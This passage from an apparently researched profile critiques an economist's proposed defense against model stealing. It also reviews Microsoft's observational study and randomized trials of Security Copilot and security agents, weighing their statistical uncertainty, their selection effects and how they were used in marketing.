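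When inputs are correlated, the service can also mislead a thief with less error in its predictions. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, each with a slope of 3 and a variance of 8.3, and the correlation between them is 0.5. If the service stretches both with γ = 0.2, the errors tend to have the same sign, and the systematic part of the mean squared error is 8.96. If it stretches one and shrinks the other, with γ = 0.2 and γ = −0.2, the errors partly cancel and the systematic part drops to 2.99. The thief still gets both slopes wrong by 20 percent, estimating 3.6 and 2.4.

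### What the method does not protect

Grana presents the paper as a proof of concept. It covers only linear and logistic regression and uses no real data. It assumes that thieves fit a standard regression and do not reason about the defense. The paper does not address thieves who only want to copy the predictions, for example by training a neural network on the service's answers.

The method protects less well against copying than the paper suggests. In the linear example, the thief ends up with the line 2 + 3.6x. Its mean squared error against the true model is 0.36 × 8.3 = 2.99, compared with 3.35 for paying customers, because fitting a line averages out the random part. Grana writes that the method also protects against thieves who take the parameters in order to replicate the service, but in this example the stolen copy is slightly more accurate than the service. The method does protect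 the slope itself, which the company deciding on an advertisement would want to know.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber later tested the defense against copying in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025). They targeted three neural networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as birds and trucks, with 92 to 97 percent accuracy. The attacker sends in images, receives only the name of the class for each, and trains a new network on the results. Without any defense, a copy of one network, made with 45,000 queries using images from that network's own training set, matched the original's answers on 93.5 percent of test images.

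Oliynyk and colleagues then tested Grana's method and a defense by Cao and Gong that perturbs outputs. They allowed each to change only about 1 percent of the labels, because they reasoned that customers would not accept many more wrong answers. In most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1 percent, and they judged both defenses ineffective. They reported only combined results for the two defenses and did not give the noise settings they used.

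This is good evidence against relying on the method to stop the copying of image classifiers that return only labels. It does little to test the paper's narrower claim, because the attackers wanted a network that behaved like the original, and nobody measured whether they had recovered its parameters. The cap on changed labels also left about 99 percent of the attacker's training data untouched, while the regression defense slightly distorts nearly every answer. A direct test would apply the method to a regression service that returns numbers and compare the attacker's estimated coefficients with the true ones.

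## Measuring generative AI in security work at Microsoft

The May 2020 paper on model stealing is the earliest work connecting Grana with Microsoft. Grana's July 2019 CV lists the RAND post as current, along with consulting since 2014 for the Institute of Spatial Economic Analysis in Redlands, California. The 2020 paper still lists RAND as well, while papers from November 2024 and March 2025 list only Microsoft. The most recent mentions are in two Microsoft papers from October 2025 by other people, who thank Grana for contributing but give no job title or employer.

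Searches by name found no job title at Microsoft, no account of what Grana did there between 2020 and 2024, and no newer curriculum vitae. They also found no statement by Grana on AI risk, alignment or regulation. These were general searches, so they could have missed an interview or talk on those subjects.

The 2024 and 2025 papers are about whether a Microsoft product makes security and IT teams work better. Their first author is James Bono, who had already written with Grana about auctions and price collusion. Bono is an economist in Microsoft's Security division whose work includes measuring security risk and studying demand for security products, according to the company's profile, *James Bono*.

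### What Security Copilot does

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that investigates and resolves an organization's security incidents. Software monitors the organization's computers, raises alerts about suspicious activity, and groups related alerts into incidents. An analyst then decides whether each incident is harmless and, if it isn't, may disconnect a machine, delete malicious files, or restrict a user's account. Most teams cannot keep up, and by one estimate as many as 67 percent of incidents go unresolved.

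Security Copilot is an assistant built on a language model. Its main feature for this work is a readable summary of an incident, which an analyst would otherwise piece together from separate alerts. It also suggests responses, explains malicious scripts, looks up information about known threats, and turns a question in ordinary English into a search of the security logs.

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used customers' records to see whether organizations closed incidents faster after adopting generative AI. They measured mean time to resolution (MTTR), the average time from when an analyst opens an incident to when it is marked resolved.

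### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

The records cover 180 days, from March 3 to August 30, 2024. An organization counted as an adopter from the day it first used Copilot. A large bank is more likely than a small school to buy such a product and also runs its security differently, so comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers therefore used propensity score matching. They estimated each organization's probability of adopting from its industry, country, market segment and number of Microsoft security licenses, then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose estimated probability was closest.

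They kept adopters that had run Copilot at least 200 times and had at least 15 incidents both before and after adoption. They dropped incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, because long delays often come from shift changes or new priorities. This left 89 adopters with 52,698 incidents and 88 non-adopters (two adopters had the same match) with 42,824, for a total of 95,522 incidents.

The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that adopted something with the change in a group that did not. Suppose resolution times rise by 20 percent at the non-adopters because attacks are getting harder to investigate, and fall by 16 percent at the adopters. The adopters' times are then 0.84/1.20 = 0.70 of what they would be under the general trend, a reduction of 30 percent.

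The authors estimated this with a regression:

log(TTR) = α + ηA + Σₜ(γₜMₜ + βₜMₜA) + controls

TTR is the time to resolve one incident. A is 1 for an adopter and 0 for a non-adopter. Mₜ is 1 if the incident came in month t after adoption, where t runs from 1 to 3 and month 3 includes all later incidents. For a non-adopter, months are counted from the adoption date of its paired adopter. The coefficient η measures the difference between adopters and non-adopters before adoption, γₜ the change in resolution time common to both groups, and βₜ the additional change among adopters. The estimated reduction in resolution time is 1 − e^βₜ. The controls include the week, country, industry, incident severity, number of alerts in the incident, and the products that raised those alerts.

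The logarithm makes the comparison proportional. If one organization's average rises from 10 minutes to 12, the model predicts that another's will rise from 100 to 120 rather than to 102.

### An imprecise 30 percent

Adopters showed no significant change in the first two months and a 30.13 percent reduction in the third. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's log-scale standard errors (.1806 for the third month).

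| Months after adoption | Change in resolution time | 95% interval | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3% | −20% to +33% | .8191 |
| 2 | −13% | −34% to +15% | .3956 |
| 3 or more | −30% | −51% to −0.5% | .0487 |

The first estimate's sign is not legible in the paper, but its p-value is consistent with a slight slowdown. The second estimate's reported p-value does not match its standard error, which implies a p-value of about .33, but neither the reported nor the implied value is close to significance.

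The third interval runs from almost no effect to a halving of resolution times. It is this wide despite the 95,522 incidents because incidents in one organization share the same staff and habits, so they provide much less independent information than the same number of unrelated incidents would. Bono and colleagues suggest that the estimates grow because teams need time to learn the tool, but the intervals overlap so much that the growth could also be chance. If Copilot had no effect and the three months were independent tests, there would still be about a 14 percent chance of at least one result being significant at the 5 percent level.

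The authors varied their choices to see whether the third-month result survived:

| Change to the analysis | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Control for the type of alert | 28.57% | .061 |
| Remove the minimum incident time | 22.60% | .164 |
| Require 400 uses of Copilot | 30.23% | .055 |
| Require only 100 uses | 30.44% | .046 |
| Include incidents of up to two days | 31.84% | .064 |

The size of the estimate is fairly stable, but only one of the five estimates is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The paper describes the results as robust at the 10 percent level, except when the minimum incident time is removed. Its description of the method never defines that minimum. Very short incidents have a lot of influence because the model uses logarithms, so going from ten seconds to five counts as much as going from ten hours to five. Also requiring 20 incidents before and after adoption,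 instead of 15, returned the estimate to 30.20 percent (p = .0625). A separate regression on organizations with at least 100 incidents in each period gave 33.69 percent (p = .039).

The regression also uses averages of the logarithms of resolution times, which track the typical incident, while the headline is about MTTR, an ordinary mean that a few long incidents can dominate. The typical time and the mean fall by the same percentage only if the spread of resolution times changes in the same way in both groups.

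### Why adopters might have improved anyway

Matching accounts only for differences that appear in Microsoft's records. Bono and colleagues give the example of a SOC that adopts Copilot because its budget has grown. The larger budget may also pay for more analysts, training and other software, and the regression's estimate of Copilot's effect would include the effects of those too.

They also point out that Copilot has the same list price for every customer, so those who expect to benefit most are the most likely to buy it. Even if Copilot caused all of the improvement among adopters, the estimate would overstate how much it would help non-adopters.

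The minimum of 200 uses adds to this problem because it excludes customers who tried the product and gave up. Lowering the minimum to 100 made no difference, but that still excludes the least enthusiastic customers. The paper also doesn't report whether the two groups' resolution times moved together before adoption, which would have been a direct check on the assumption behind the method. Given these gaps, the statement that adopters clearly "observed a productivity gain" is too confident. The data favor a gain, but they fit a negligible one nearly as well as a large one.

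### Four more measures

A team can also improve its MTTR by closing incidents carelessly. The follow-up study helps here because one of its measures is how often incidents have to be reopened. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, looked at four outcomes in security and device management:

- **Alerts per incident.** Fewer alerts could mean that analysts stopped an attack earlier. They could also mean that the attack was smaller, or that the software grouped the alerts differently.
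- **Reopened incidents.** Fewer reopenings suggest that analysts got more cases right the first time. But an attack that an analyst wrongly dismisses, and nobody notices, never gets reopened.
- **Time to classify a data loss prevention alert.** These alerts warn that someone may be sending sensitive information where it should not go. The measure covers the speed of the decision and leaves out whether it was right.
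- **Time to resolve a device policy conflict.** Such a conflict arises when two policies give a laptop or phone incompatible settings. This is everyday IT administration and has little to do with SOC work.

The paper reports "robust and statistically and practically significant" improvements in all four among organizations using generative AI. It again cautions that unobserved differences between organizations prevent it from identifying a causal effect.

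### The randomized trials

Microsoft researchers dealt with the selection problem in a series of trials that randomly assigned people to work with or without the AI. Grana is not an author of any of the four described here.

Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, gave outside subjects four tasks, including summarizing an incident and analyzing a script. The first trial tested newcomers to security and the second tested experienced professionals. Bono and Xu (2024), summarizing the results in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, report that the quality of work improved by 35 percent for newcomers and 7 percent for professionals.

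In Bono and Xu's trial, 181 freelancers troubleshot sign-in and device problems in a simulated small company. Those with Copilot were 34.53 percent more accurate and took 29.79 percent less time. The time comparison holds accuracy constant, because otherwise someone who gave up on a hard question would look fast. Both groups could use other AI tools, and a quarter of those without Copilot did, so the trial measured what Copilot adds to the tools people already have.

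The 2024 study presents the similarity between its 30 percent estimate and these results as encouraging. But the trials timed people doing set tasks, while the study measured how long real incidents stayed open. The study's interval, from 0.5 to 51 percent, is also wide enough to agree with almost any positive result.

The two papers from October 2025 test agents, which carry out a task themselves and hand the result to a person. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) studies an agent that helps administrators manage the rules for who may log in, and from where. Among 162 administrators, those with the agent scored 48 percent higher and worked 43 percent faster at equal accuracy. The largest gain was in spotting missing security policies, where the average score rose from 0.15 to a still low 0.46 out of 1. The trial's four tasks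 matched the agent's four functions, so the result does not carry over to the rest of an administrator's job.

### Where the phishing gains came from

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that sorts suspicious emails that employees report. This study is the most informative of the trials because it separates the effect of the agent's filtering from the effect of its advice.

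Bono had 167 analysts judge 25 emails each. One group worked without AI. An AI agent sorted the emails for a second group, putting those it classified as malicious first, and provided its verdicts and explanations. A third group received the emails in the same order but did not know the agent had arranged them. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono planted some false verdicts to see how analysts would react.

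Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming that they review only the emails the agent flags, as they do in the actual product. Bono attributes 83 percent of the improvement to this filtering and 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, so a perfect filter makes malicious emails 8.5 times as common in the queue, even if analysts work no differently. Analysts with the agent spent longer on each malicious email, which reduced the gain. With a less accurate agent and more malicious mail, the gain drops to 3.1 times.

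When a planted error labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed the email 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for analysts without AI. When the agent wrongly labeled a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict were not significantly more likely to make the same mistake. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the emails the agent has cleared, because they would mostly agree with it.

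That is a reasonable way to save time, but it leaves nobody to catch the agent's misses. In the scenario where the agent finds only 80 percent of malicious emails, analysts and the agent together caught 70 percent, while analysts alone caught 79 percent. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for experience. Bono interprets this as no loss of protection, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a moderate loss.

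### A vendor testing its own product

All of these authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the product and uses such results to market it. In a post for customers, Microsoft wrote that a recent study had shown Security Copilot "reduced mean time to resolution by 30%." If Microsoft meant the 2024 study, it presented an association as a causal effect. A Microsoft brochure, *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, cites "studies from live operations" and randomized trials as evidence that the company's agents bring "immediate" value. The 2024 study examined an assistant rather than agents, and found no significant change for two months.

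The papers are more careful than the advertising. Bono, Grana and Xu published their equation, sample rules and the check that failed. They also disclosed the standard errors, so readers can see how uncertain the 30 percent is. In the trials, random assignment rules out that Microsoft simply compared its best customers with the rest. The 2025 papers include the payment rules and much of the scoring method.

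Disclosure does not address Microsoft's choices before publication about which products to test, on which tasks, and which results to release. Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, described the findings from the company's wider program of Copilot trials as good, "mostly, not all," and readers of only the published papers cannot tell how many disappointing results are missing. An outsider would also need Microsoft's customer records to repeat either of Grana's studies.

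The product has also changed since then. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), Freitas and Gharib, who also work for Microsoft, describe an agent that investigates incidents by itself, looking for parts of an attack not covered by existing alerts. The agent produced new alerts for about 15 percent of the incidents it investigated, and customers judged 80.1 percent of the alerts they graded to be correct. It does a different job from the 2024 assistant, so the earlier estimates are a poor guide to what a customer would gain from Security Copilot today.

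### Evidence from outside Microsoft

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) watched analysts use a different assistant in a university SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during a 14-month study and built the assistant around the existing routine. The assistant gathers evidence from the security tools and drafts a report, but the analyst decides how to close the case.

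Six analysts used the assistant on 108 cases they chose themselves. They kept at least some of its draft text in 91 percent of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67 percent. The difference came largely from the analysts' local knowledge. The assistant reached no clear verdict on 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of encrypted connection, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

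Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50 percent of their time per case. This is in line with Microsoft's numbers, but it rests on a few willing users and on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. The researchers were also evaluating their own tool, although they were not selling it. More usefully, they found that analysts became much more willing to use the drafts once the assistant attached screenshots from the original security tools, because they could then check a claim without repeating the search. MTTR includes the time analysts spend on such checks but does not measure it separately.

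That time affects whether an assistant is worth its price. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models the costs of using language models in a SOC, including the time analysts spend checking output and redoing work the model got wrong. In simulations over a range of assumptions, most setups lost money. Only accurate models with low setup costs and predictable performance paid off, and a model's price mattered less than how much it could do without supervision. For the most accurate models, full autonomy raised the setup cost a SOC could safely afford from about 10 percent of its yearly running costs to between 80 and 90 percent.

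These results probably understate what current systems can do, because Casoria and colleagues took their accuracy figures from benchmarks published in 2024 and 2025. The distinction between time and money still applies to Grana's studies. MTTR is measured from the moment an analyst opens an incident and includes any time the analyst spends on something else. A 30 percent reduction could therefore save much less than 30 percent of the labor, and the 2024 study does not measure labor or subtract the cost of Copilot.
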